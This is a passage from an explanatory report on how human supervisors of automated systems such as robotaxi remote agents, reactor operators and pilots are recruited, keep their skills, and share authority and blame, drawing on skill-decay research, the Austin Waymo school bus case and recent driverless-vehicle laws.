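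This describes the hard part of the job better than the routine work, in which remote agents check whether a car is empty and motorway operators close lanes by a fixed procedure. The tasks that need a person also change over time. In 2014, Cummings thought it extremely difficult for a driverless car to follow a traffic officer's gestures, because computer vision was immature. By February 2026, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week.

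When the automation fails, supervisors may need the other levels again too. Cummings compares two flights from 2009. After birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549, the captain judged that he could not reach an airport and landed on the Hudson River, while the flight computers kept the aircraft trimmed and at the right gliding speed. On Air France flight 447, ice caused false speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew had to fly by hand while diagnosing the fault, and the aircraft crashed.

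Cummings adds a fourth level, expertise, which people gain only by using their knowledge in widely varying conditions. On this account, a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same time. Employers should therefore ask candidates how many kinds of fault they have handled, not just how long they have worked. This expertise is hard to gain at a very reliable plant because faults there are rare.

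### From the mill floor to the screen

The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff watched operators go through this change in American pulp and paper mills in the early 1980s and described it in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Before the mills brought in computers, operators judged the pulp by its look, smell and feel. One man could tell the condition of the paper coming off a roller from the static electricity in his hair. Afterwards, the operators sat in a control room and relied on numbers instead.

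Zuboff called the old know-how "action-centred" skill, because people had learned it with their bodies and often could not put it into words. The new work required "intellective" skill, the ability to reason from data about something they could no longer touch. An operator had to believe that a number stood for real pulp in a vat, and then work out what a change in it meant. Some very good operators found this hard at first. It also mattered whether managers used the computers simply to replace the operators' judgment, or taught operators to interpret the new information and let them act on it.

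German sociologists, notably Fritz Böhle, found that the older kind of knowledge, which they call *Erfahrungswissen* (experience-based knowledge), persists. In their studies of computer-controlled machine tools and chemical plants, experienced workers still listened to the cutter or the pump. They also developed a feel for the screens, and might distrust a trend line that looked unsteady even though every value was within its limits. Workers said this let them act before an alarm sounded.

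Both lines of research rely mainly on interviews and observation, which are good at revealing skills nobody has written down but can't show how often operators' hunches are wrong. A plant could measure this by having operators log their suspicions as they arise, then checking how many were followed by a real fault. Until somebody does this on a large scale, it seems sensible to teach operators the theory and also send them to the equipment regularly.

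Remote vehicle staff cannot walk out to the car, so they depend on what the company transmits. Zoox's tool lets them both see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up. Motional gives its agents data from the exterior cameras and sensors but no sound from the cabin.

### Who gets the jobs

Employers' entry requirements differ widely, and so do the bodies that check them.

| Job | Formal requirements | Experience and training | Who tests or checks |
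|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, ordinary agents | Driving licence, five years' clean record; good English if overseas | Simulations, supervised live work, a test for each type of request | Waymo |
| Waymo, Event Response Team | Same checks; based in the US | The most senior agents, with specialised training | Waymo |
| Tesla, remote operators | US licence for at least three years, clean record | Ride-hailing or similar work preferred; classroom and behind-the-wheel training | Tesla |
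| Aurora, remote specialists | US licence, five years' driving history, clean record | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice; some are former commercial drivers | Aurora |
| US reactor operators | Federal licence for a particular plant, medical examination | Often more than a year of training; written exam and operating test | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| German technical supervisors | Certificate of good conduct, driving records | Technical qualification | State authority, when it approves the area of operation |
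| German factory automation technicians | No special licence to supervise robots | Typically a three-and-a-half-year apprenticeship | Chamber of commerce, by final exam |

The robotaxi and lorry companies screen mainly for trustworthiness and a good driving record. May Mobility, unusually, requires experience of remote operations and strongly prefers a relevant degree. The companies teach recruits the rest themselves, which takes about 60 days at Motional. They also set and mark their own exams, whereas the US government examines reactor operators itself, on both normal operation and emergencies.

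Part of the difference comes from the jobs, since most Waymo agents answer a short question and move on, whereas a German technical supervisor has to investigate why a vehicle stopped. Germany's ordinance on driverless vehicles, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), requires the vehicle's keeper to submit the supervisor's good-conduct certificate and driving records. A 2021 draft would also have required supervisors to have a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in engineering. Bitkom (2021), Germany's digital industry association, listed this requirement first among the points it thought would make driverless vehicles much less economical to run.

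In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom asks for the law to let a company, instead of a named individual, be the technical supervisor and assign the tasks to its staff. It also objects to the rule that people responsible for maintenance must hold a master craftsman's certificate or an engineering degree, which it says creates an artificial shortage of skilled workers. It would accept vocational training, for instance in mechatronics, plus a course from the vehicle's manufacturer. The maintenance proposal is reasonable, even though Bitkom represents companies that would save on wages, because a manufacturer's course can cover the particular vehicle better than a general degree. Spreading the supervisor's job across a company is riskier, because each employee may then know only one part of the job.

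### California's clauses

California's April 2026 rules treat remote assistants and remote drivers very differently. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (California DMV), the part that covers test vehicles, allows a company to send a request only to an assistant it has trained and certified for that type of request. Everyone must first complete basic training, with an assessment, on the automated driving system, the tools, and how to pass a problem on. The assistant must hold a valid driving licence, but the clause does not require it to be from a particular place.

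A remote driver needs a state permit as well as the company's certificate. They must have held a licence for the past three years, with no more than one penalty point and no injury crash for which they were at fault. A conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years disqualifies them. Remote drivers of heavy lorries must also meet federal standards for commercial drivers.

It makes sense to set stricter requirements for someone who steers, but this division works less well for lorries. If a road closes, a remote assistant may have to help choose another route for a vehicle that is too tall for some bridges and too heavy for some streets. The rules forbid choosing this route with ordinary map apps alone, because they don't show where a lorry may legally go. Professional lorry drivers learn to check this, but the assistant needs only an ordinary driving licence, so the company's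 own training has to cover it.

### One question at a time, or the whole job

California's rules largely follow Waymo's existing method, which the company's letter to Markey describes as matching training to the complexity of the situation. Agents must pass a test for each type of request. If an agent makes a mistake, Waymo withdraws the certificate at once and requires retraining.

Narrow certificates have advantages. A person can quickly master one kind of question, and the company can measure how often they answer it correctly. They also don't need an engineering degree to see that a passenger has left a bag on the seat. Harder cases go to the Event Response Team.

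The weakness is that the software usually decides which type of request to send. Suppose a car requests a path round a parked van, and an agent with the right certificate draws one. The path is clear of vehicles but crosses a fire hose, because the van belongs to a crew fighting a fire. The agent handled the request correctly, but the software had chosen the wrong type of request. If a fleet makes 50,000 requests a day and the software picks the right type 99% of the time, 500 requests a day may reach someone with no training for the real problem.

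A reactor operator is licensed for one plant and nearly everything that can go wrong there, while a Waymo agent is certified for one kind of question in every city the company serves. The reactor licence suits the first view, since the crew has to deal with whatever happens. Narrow certificates can work on the second view if each agent knows enough to notice when a question doesn't fit the scene and passes it on. That ability is worth testing. Waymo already trains agents on replays of real events, so it could include scenes in which the question is wrong and compare how often ordinary agents, the Event Response Team and experienced professional drivers notice.

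Broad expertise would not prevent every mistake. In the Austin school bus case, an engineer who only glanced at the picture might have given the car the same wrong answer.

### Agents without American licences

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey calls this an unprecedented safety risk. It argues that agents influence how cars behave on American roads, that a US licence shows they have passed an exam on American rules, and that a foreign licence is no substitute because the rules differ. Motional was the only other company in the inquiry with agents who lack a US licence, and those few cannot get one because of a physical disability. Markey's office also asks whether the agent in the school bus case held a US licence, but does not answer the question.

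Waymo replies that its overseas agents never drive the cars and do not handle the most complex and urgent tasks. It continuously checks that their licences are valid and requires B2-level English, roughly enough for a fluent conversation with a native speaker. It also trains them in the road rules where the cars operate.

Markey's office is right that the rules matter. Most countries outside North America, for example, don't require oncoming traffic to stop for a school bus. But a US licence is only indirect evidence that someone knows the relevant rules. Each state issues its own licences, so an agent in Michigan who helps a car in California has probably never taken California's test. Waymo could have every agent, in both countries, take the written test for each state they serve. Motional's exception also suggests that people can learn this job without being able to drive.

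Waymo probably has most of the data needed to settle the dispute, since it scores its agents on correctness and speed. It could publish the share of wrong answers given by agents in each country, comparing only requests of the same type made at the same time of day. Suppose agents in the US get one answer in 1,000 wrong and agents in the Philippines get two in 1,000 wrong. Waymo would need to check about 23,500 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 3,000 cars each made one request an hour, and each group answered half, collecting that many answers would take about 16 hours.

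Dangerous mistakes are probably much rarer. If they were a thousand times rarer, the same comparison would take nearly two years, and the software would have changed many times by then. Waymo could instead add recorded scenes, such as a school bus with its stop sign out, to the agents' normal queue without telling them. It could then report how many each group got wrong and whether agents who had passed an American driving test did better.

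## Whether skills last when they are seldom used

Skill decay is psychologists' term for the loss of knowledge or skill through lack of use. An agent who passes a test in January may fail it in July if they haven't used the knowledge in between. Supervisors of reliable systems are especially prone to skill decay because the faults they trained for rarely happen.

The skills and knowledge an operator needs fade in different ways. In the stirred vessel whose cooling pump stopped, the operator may need hand skill to bring the temperature down with a valve without overshooting, diagnosis to tell a stopped pump from a broken thermometer, and a fixed procedure to restart the unit in the right order. The operator also has to know the current state of the plant, for example that a fitter took the standby pump apart that morning. This last kind of knowledge goes out of date within hours, and an operator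 regains it by following the process or from a good handover. Training may help indirectly, since Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defence, cite research suggesting that highly skilled people regain their grasp of a situation sooner after an interruption.

### How much people lose

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, stopped doing it for a while and were then retested. They measured the loss as an effect size, *d*, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores differ). If *d* is −1, the average person after the break scores about as well as the person ranked 16th from the bottom among 100 freshly trained people.

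Performance declined more on mental tasks (average *d* = −1.15, or about the 13th percentile) than on physical tasks (−0.75, or about the 23rd). Accuracy declined much more than speed (−1.00 compared with −0.32). An operator who is out of practice may therefore act nearly as fast as before but make more mistakes, which a drill that measures only speed would not show.

The paper's main figure is a *d* of −1.4 after more than a year without practice. This means that about 92% of freshly trained people would do better than the average person after the break. Arthur and colleagues instead describe it as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, which misreads the statistic and makes the loss sound small. Only three of the 178 results covered more than a year, and half covered a week or less. The loss was also larger in the second week (−1.5) than between one and three months (−0.65).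 Skills don't recover without practice, so researchers probably tested different tasks at different intervals. The averages are therefore better evidence of which skills fade than of how fast they fade.

The results for fixed procedures conflict. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, better than continuous tasks, such as tracking a target or solving problems. They had expected the opposite, and suspected that the comparison was skewed because most of the continuous tasks in their data were mental ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis, found more decay for fixed sequences, and also for tasks that demanded more thought. Whichever result is right, a supervisor can keep a checklist for a fixed sequence.

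*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, found that people who did not use a skill lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed after about 13 months. For example, if training raised the share of steps an operator got right from 40% to 80%, that share would fall to about 60% after 6.5 months without use.

These figures cover only skills that involve movement. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, an earlier version of the same analysis, left out tests in which people only recited a procedure or recognised the right answer. The figures are therefore little guide to how long diagnostic skills last, and these may well fade faster. Tatel also cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a first aid and life-support test two years after qualifying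 in it.

### Sixteen airline pilots

Airline pilots practise much more than the volunteers in most experiments, and they use automation every day. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. They flew some stretches on autopilot, some by hand with a display that showed them how to steer, and some by hand without it. Only two ever practised flying without either aid at work.

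They could mostly still fly well by hand. On the way to the airport without either aid, they left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities and their assigned altitude five times. They had more trouble in the busy moment when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

The pilots did worse at the thinking that goes with hand-flying. When the researchers took away the computer that normally handles navigation, nearly all the pilots could still operate the old radio equipment, although none of them practised with it. But seven of the 16 missed the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors. The correct course and heights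 were on a chart in front of the pilots. Their errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly switching off the system that warns of such failures. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 left their assigned altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who did not compare the faulty altimeter with the others. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

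About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their mental skills by following what the automation does. That is plausible, but some people may be both more distractible and worse at navigation.

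The study had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by hand, and nobody had tested the same 16 pilots earlier in their careers. But all of them said they had once been thoroughly trained in radio navigation, so skill decay is the most likely explanation. An older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe supports this explanation. Researchers trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had survived well, but their mental skills, such as remembering steps and recognising abnormal situations, had become much worse.

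### Refreshing a plant start-up

*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) compared three kinds of refresher training on a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. In each of three experiments, 80 engineering students spent two hours learning a start-up procedure of at least 13 steps, which they had to complete within three or four minutes while checking the level of a tank. In the first, the steps never varied. In the second, the last four steps depended on the temperature of the heaters. In the third, the students had to carry out another short sequence whenever one of the tanks became too full or too empty.

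A week later, a quarter of the students in each experiment practised the start-up again, a quarter were tested on it, and a quarter rehearsed it without touching the plant, for instance by picturing the steps. The rest had no refresher. After another week, everyone had to start up the plant without help.

The refreshers reduced mistakes in all three experiments, and practice worked best. This is slightly surprising, because people who learn facts from a text often remember them better after a test than after more study. In an earlier experiment by Kluge and Frank, having people carry out the procedure as a test worked better than only asking them about it. This is a reason for employers to be wary of refresher courses that end in a written quiz.

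Two weeks is short compared with the months between real faults, and the researchers excluded students who had not mastered the start-up in the first week. The final test used the procedure the students had already learned, so the experiments support regular practice of known procedures, but they did not test whether such practice helps with an unfamiliar fault.

According to *What should I do now?*, the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. The paper also describes a small field trial in which 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after practising emergencies in virtual reality.

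### How rarely one person meets a fault

How much practice supervisors need in a skill depends on how often they use it on the job. Suppose a particular fault happens 50 times a year across a robotaxi fleet with 70 agents on duty around the clock. Keeping one desk staffed all week takes about five people, so the company employs about 350 agents. On average, each agent would handle the fault once every seven years.

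In general, if a fault happens *n* times a year at random and *s* people share the work equally, the chance that one of them does not meet it at all in *t* years is

e^(−*nt*/*s*).

In this example, an agent has an 87% chance of not meeting the fault in a year, and a 49% chance of not meeting it in five years. The fault will be new to most of the agents who have to deal with it, even though the company may consider it routine because it happens about once a week. If better software halves the number of faults, each agent will meet this one once in 14 years on average.

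Specialists get more frequent practice. If only 70 of the 350 agents handle this type of request, each of them meets the fault about every 17 months. This is a good argument for Waymo's separate certificates and its Event Response Team, though fewer people are then available when many cars have the same fault at once.

A plant operator can work a whole career without seeing a particular fault. If the fault happens once in ten years and five crews share the shifts, each crew meets it once in 50 years on average. An operator who works there for 30 years has a 55% chance of never seeing it. Twenty similar plants would have two such faults a year in total, so a company or an industry can collect experience that no single operator will have.

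### Supervisors who never did the work by hand

The first supervisors of many automated systems had done the same work manually, but their successors may never have done it. Hawley and colleagues repeat Bainbridge's warning that the present generation of automated systems may be "riding on the skills" of former manual operators. Casner and colleagues think the pilots in their study kept their hand-flying skills because they had once practised them until they took little thought. They caution that the result may not hold for pilots whose early training includes less hand-flying.

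The Patriot air defence system can identify and engage targets by itself while its crew monitors it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The official inquiries named training as a contributing factor and criticised its emphasis on rote drills. Hawley and colleagues observed that crews learned facts in the classroom and which buttons to press in the simulator, but got little practice in deciding what to do in a given situation. The crews' judgment was weak because training had given them too little chance to develop it, not because it had faded through disuse, so refresher courses of the same kind would not have helped. This evidence comes from inquiries and observation, so it cannot show how much better crews with different training would have done.

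Hawley and colleagues also pass on a recommendation that people learn to operate a system manually before they learn the automated version, so that they have some basis for judging what the automation does. Toyota follows a similar rule in its factories. The evidence from process plants is mostly descriptive. Zuboff, for example, describes mill operators who had judged pulp by touch before they moved to a control room. A direct test would give the same simulated faults to operators who once ran a plant manually and to equally experienced colleagues who never did, and compare the results.

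Robotaxi and driverless lorry companies still benefit from skills that people learned elsewhere. Some of Aurora's remote specialists, for example, are former commercial drivers. If these companies succeed, fewer people will hold driving jobs. A shortage of people who can drive a car is a long way off, but people who know how to handle a heavy lorry could become scarce sooner. According to Interiano, Aurora's new training partnership in Texas covers diagnostics, sensor calibration and repairs, so it will produce technicians rather than lorry drivers.

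### What each remedy can prepare people for

| Remedy | Most useful for | Least useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on time | Hand control, a feel for normal running | Serious faults, which nobody can safely cause in a working plant |
| Simple simulator | Frequent, cheap practice of procedures and diagnosis | Fast reactions, teamwork under pressure |
| Full simulator | Emergencies that need speed and coordination | Faults that nobody has programmed |
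| Replay of recorded events | Odd cases that a colleague has already met | Faults that have not happened yet |
| Unannounced drills | Noticing a fault without a warning | Actions too dangerous to rehearse on live equipment |
| Rotation between jobs | Variety, knowledge of the equipment | Faults that are rare everywhere |

The mental skills that need the most practice are also the cheapest to practise. Casner and colleagues point to good evidence that simulators on ordinary computers can maintain them, so an operator could practise diagnosis for half an hour every week without waiting for a slot in a full simulator. One result in the 1998 meta-analysis supports more realistic practice: people lost about twice as much skill when they were tested in different conditions from those in which they had learned (a *d* of −2.07 compared with −0.94). But only four of the 178 results involved different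 conditions, so this is weak evidence for buying the most expensive simulator.

Hands-on practice has to include the skills that people would otherwise lose. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes switched off the autopilot to practise but left on the display that showed them how to steer. Casner and colleagues think this is probably not enough to maintain the skill of reading the instruments.

American reactor operators have the most thorough arrangement for keeping skills in use. To keep their licences active, they must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter. They must also pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification cycle, which lasts no more than two years. Federal rules list the manoeuvres and faults they must practise, some of them every year. This mix of hands-on time and simulator work limits how long any listed skill can go unused, but it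 works less well for faults that are not on the list.

Waymo requires all its agents to recertify every six months, according to its letter to Senator Markey. If the 2025 meta-analysis applied to their work, an agent who had not seen a type of case in that time would have lost nearly half the accuracy gained in training on it. Agents answer ordinary requests every day, so this matters mainly for rare ones. In the fleet example, an agent on this schedule would practise the rare fault 14 times for each time it happened in real work, if the test included it. Waymo's team has not used its tool for prompting a stopped car onto the shoulder in real work, so its skill with the tool comes entirely from practice.

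When an agent at May Mobility handles a request badly, the company turns the event into a simulation for training. Replaying events this way could let all 350 agents in the fleet example practise handling a fault that only one of them had met. The other road users in a plain recording don't react if the trainee chooses differently, so a recording is better for practising interpretation than a sequence of decisions.

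People expect something to go wrong in a scheduled simulator session. Unannounced drills avoid this problem. Casner and colleagues, for example, disabled the warnings without telling the pilots. Airport security services similarly add false images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A control room could insert a false reading into a training display during a quiet shift, but a drill on the live display might distract the crew from a real fault.

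Rotating operators between the control room and the plant helps them connect the numbers on their screens with the equipment. But rotation does not give the group more faults to practise on, and if everyone takes a turn at a specialist job, each person sees its rare cases less often. Rotation works best when a few people spend time where faults are common, such as at a newly opened site.

Trainers can prepare people for faults nobody has imagined only by teaching habits that help with many faults. One habit is comparing a suspect instrument with the others, which five of the 16 pilots did not do when the altimeter lagged. An instructor can teach it by making a different instrument give a false reading each time.

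### What this means for the three views

The first view depends most on skills that last, because under it the operator may have to take over at once. The reactor industry shows that regular practice is possible where a few crews look after something very valuable. The same programme for hundreds of agents and thousands of cars would cost far more, although the agents could share simulators.

Under the second view, staff have less to remember, since somebody dealing with a stopped car can look up the procedure or ask a colleague. But most of their work is interpreting and deciding, and those skills fade faster than hand skills. A company that follows this view still needs its staff to practice rare cases often, even if they never touch a steering wheel.

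The evidence supports the third view if people keep doing the work whose skills fade most without practice. Hand control lasts fairly well once someone has learned it thoroughly, so a daily turn at the controls protects the skill that needs it least. Supervisors would probably gain more from regularly planning a route, predicting the next reading or finding the cause of a small fault before the software gives its answer. New staff do need time at the controls, because they are still learning hand control.

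The evidence most lacks long-term measurements of working supervisors' skills. Researchers could test the same operators when they qualify and again after six months, two years and five years, using faults they have not practised, and compare those who get regular refreshers with those who don't. Companies already have some of the data. Waymo could publish how many agents fail each part of recertification, grouped by how long ago they last faced that kind of case at work. The agents would have to take the test before retraining, because a test taken afterwards would show how quickly they relearn a skill instead of how much of it they had kept.

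## Who has the final say and who answers for the outcome

Designers usually decide in advance whether the supervisor or the machine has the final say when their actions conflict. If somebody gets hurt, courts and regulators decide who is responsible, and they may not choose whoever had the final say.

### Three ways to divide authority

Under human override, the person can always overrule the machine. Suppose the thermometer in a chemical vessel sticks at a low reading, so the controller closes the cooling valve while the vessel heats up. An operator who sees the pressure rising can open the valve by hand. But the crew at Three Mile Island used the same power to cut back emergency pumps that had started correctly.

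Under machine refusal, the machine may reject a person's command. In 1970, the first officer of an Air Canada airliner landing at Toronto raised the spoilers, panels that reduce the wings' lift, while the aircraft was still in the air, and all 109 people on board died. Software that blocks the spoilers from rising in flight would prevent such a mistake. But when a Lufthansa Airbus touched down at Warsaw in 1993, its software took about nine seconds to detect the landing. Until then, it blocked the spoilers and reverse thrust that the crew needed to stop. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

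Under a mutual veto, the machine moves only if both it and the person approve. This would have kept the Cruise car in San Francisco still after it hit the pedestrian until somebody had looked at the scene. It also makes needless stops more likely. If the person and the machine each wrongly approve one in 100 dangerous moves, and their mistakes are independent, they both approve only one in 10,000. But if each also wrongly refuses two in 100 safe moves, together they block nearly four in 100. A mutual veto therefore works well where standing still is harmless. It works badly where a stopped vehicle could block an ambulance, and aircraft in flight cannot use it because they cannot stop.

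### The school bus in Austin

Robotaxi companies mostly describe an arrangement in which the car can refuse a human's guidance. Zoox promised in its letter to Markey that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo makes a narrower promise, that its system can reject any advice and is designed to refuse unsafe *path* suggestions.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin, Texas, that tested these assurances. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. The street has two lanes in each direction and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way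 was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

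The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey is right that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance, because the advice was wrong and the car followed it. Waymo may still have kept its narrower promise about paths, since the road in front of the car could well have been clear. But the law makes drivers wait even when they see nobody because a child might run out from behind the bus, and a check for immediate collisions does not cover that risk.

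The agent worked in the United States, so neither the longer network delay to the Philippines nor the foreign licences of Waymo's staff there can explain the answer. The wording of the question may have contributed, since "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB has not said why the agent gave that answer.

The car was right to stop at first. Whether it should then have acted on the agent's answer depends on the software's earlier estimate of the chance that the bus's signals were active. Suppose that estimate was 90%, and agents get this question wrong once in 100 times. In 1,000 such scenes, the signals would be active in 900, and agents would wrongly answer "No" in nine of them. In the other 100 scenes, agents would correctly answer "No" 99 times. So nine of the 108 "No" answers, or one in 12, would send the car past a bus with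 its signals on. If the estimate had been only 10%, about one "No" answer in 900 would do so.

Waymo has not published the software's confidence level. If it was fairly high, the car should have waited or sent the question to a second agent. In the 90% example, two "No" answers would reduce the risk to about one in 1,100 if the agents' mistakes were independent. The real improvement would be smaller, because both agents would see the same pictures.

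A mutual veto gives little protection if one party's input can lead the other not to use its veto. In Austin, a mutual veto would have prevented the mistake only if the car had still waited after receiving the answer, but the answer seems to have removed its reason for waiting.

### An earlier fault, and what investigators have found

Waymo cars had already passed school buses because of a software fault. Waymo described the fault in a recall filing published by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The software is designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release that Waymo deployed widely in September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus drove on because the software determined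 that they might be in the bus's way.

The filing does not mention remote staff. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, so the agent's answer in January came after the fix. The same violation can therefore start with either the software or a person, and giving one of them the final say would not prevent both kinds of violation.

The fix may not have fully worked either. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency said most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo reported the fix complete.

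The NTSB's separate investigation was still open in early December 2026 and had not determined the probable cause of the January case. The agency is also investigating similar incidents in Austin, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency has added an incident from 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB can only recommend changes, whereas an NHTSA investigation can lead to a recall.

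Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers and that none of the incidents had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. To settle this, Waymo would have to publish how many stopped school buses its cars meet, so that others could calculate the share they pass illegally. The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the cars are safer, because illegal passes rarely hit a child, whoever is driving.

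Austin's school district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo refused, and the district could not force it to comply. The company therefore had the final say over its fleet, whether one of its employees or one of its machines decided how a car responded to a particular bus.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest person can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, after which much of the public criticism fell on the crews.

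In the Austin case, this happened within two days of the NTSB publishing its preliminary account, when the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran an article headlined *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB had not made that finding. The agent did make an error, but someone else had worded the question, chosen what the agent would see, and decided that one answer was enough to release the car.

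Companies' procedures can add to the pressure on individuals. Waymo withdraws an agent's certificate after a mistake, which is sensible if the agent doesn't understand the task, but retraining one person will not make a confusing question clearer. According to Interiano, Aurora investigates how an error occurred and may then change its tools or processes.

The prosecution of the safety driver in Tempe is a harder test of Elish's idea. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and the company settled with members of the victim's family soon afterward. A year later, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

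The case fits Elish's description in one respect, as the driver was the only person to face criminal charges. But the NTSB also criticised Uber's risk assessment, driver supervision and failure to deal with complacency, as well as Arizona's oversight of testing. Uber managers had removed several safeguards that could have made up for an inattentive driver.

The case doesn't fit in another respect. The driver had a working brake pedal and steering wheel and, by the NTSB's estimate, probably enough time to use them. The driver's lawyers said the driver had been looking at work messages, not watching the show, but even on that account the driver was not watching the road. So the driver had real control and deserved some of the blame. The prosecution left out the responsibility of those who had made such a lapse likely and its consequences so severe.

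The Michigan agent's case is closer to Elish's idea, because the agent could neither steer the car nor choose the question. The comparison suggests that a fair test for any supervisor is whether they had the information, time and means to prevent the outcome. If they didn't, the blame should go mainly to whoever designed the job.

### What the laws require

Five sets of rules deal with these questions, and several of them are not yet fully in effect.

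| Law | Who must be able to stop the machine | Who pays for harm | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2026 rules | Remote assistants and remote drivers | Ordinary liability law decides | Adopted 28 April 2026, with some parts phased in |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The person in the driving seat, or a licensed operator if there is none | The insurer first, which can then claim from others | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
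| German law on driverless vehicles | The technical supervisor | The vehicle's keeper, through insurance | Since July 2021 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people assigned to oversee a high-risk system | Other laws decide | December 2027 or August 2028, after a delay |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery | Other laws decide | 20 January 2027 |

**California** mostly follows the second view, because its rules call for a driverless vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, though remote staff must still be able to immobilise it. The rules follow the first view when a company is testing with a driver at the wheel, who must be able to take over immediately.

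The rules also give people outside the company some authority. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size, hours or area, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the permit. Austin's school district, by contrast, could only request such limits from a company.

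A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue the company a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car might injure somebody. The California Assembly points out that the notice carries no set penalty, and that the police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may not know if a company fails to pass one on. A human driver would face a fine and could eventually lose their licence. Koopman suggests a points system for driverless fleets, similar to the one for human drivers, which would give the notices consequences.

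Companies must report crashes, vehicles stuck in traffic lanes, system failures and miles driven. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also requires a company to show that it could pay $5 million in damages before it can get a testing permit. This makes victims more likely to be compensated, but does not settle who was at fault.

The UK divides responsibility more explicitly. A company that wants its car authorised as self-driving must answer for how the car drives itself. If somebody sits in the driving seat as the "user-in-charge", UK law generally protects them from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is on, a protection missing from the approaches described above. They must take over when the car asks them to, and they become responsible again once the time allowed for the handover has passed. They also keep duties unrelated to driving, such as insuring the car.

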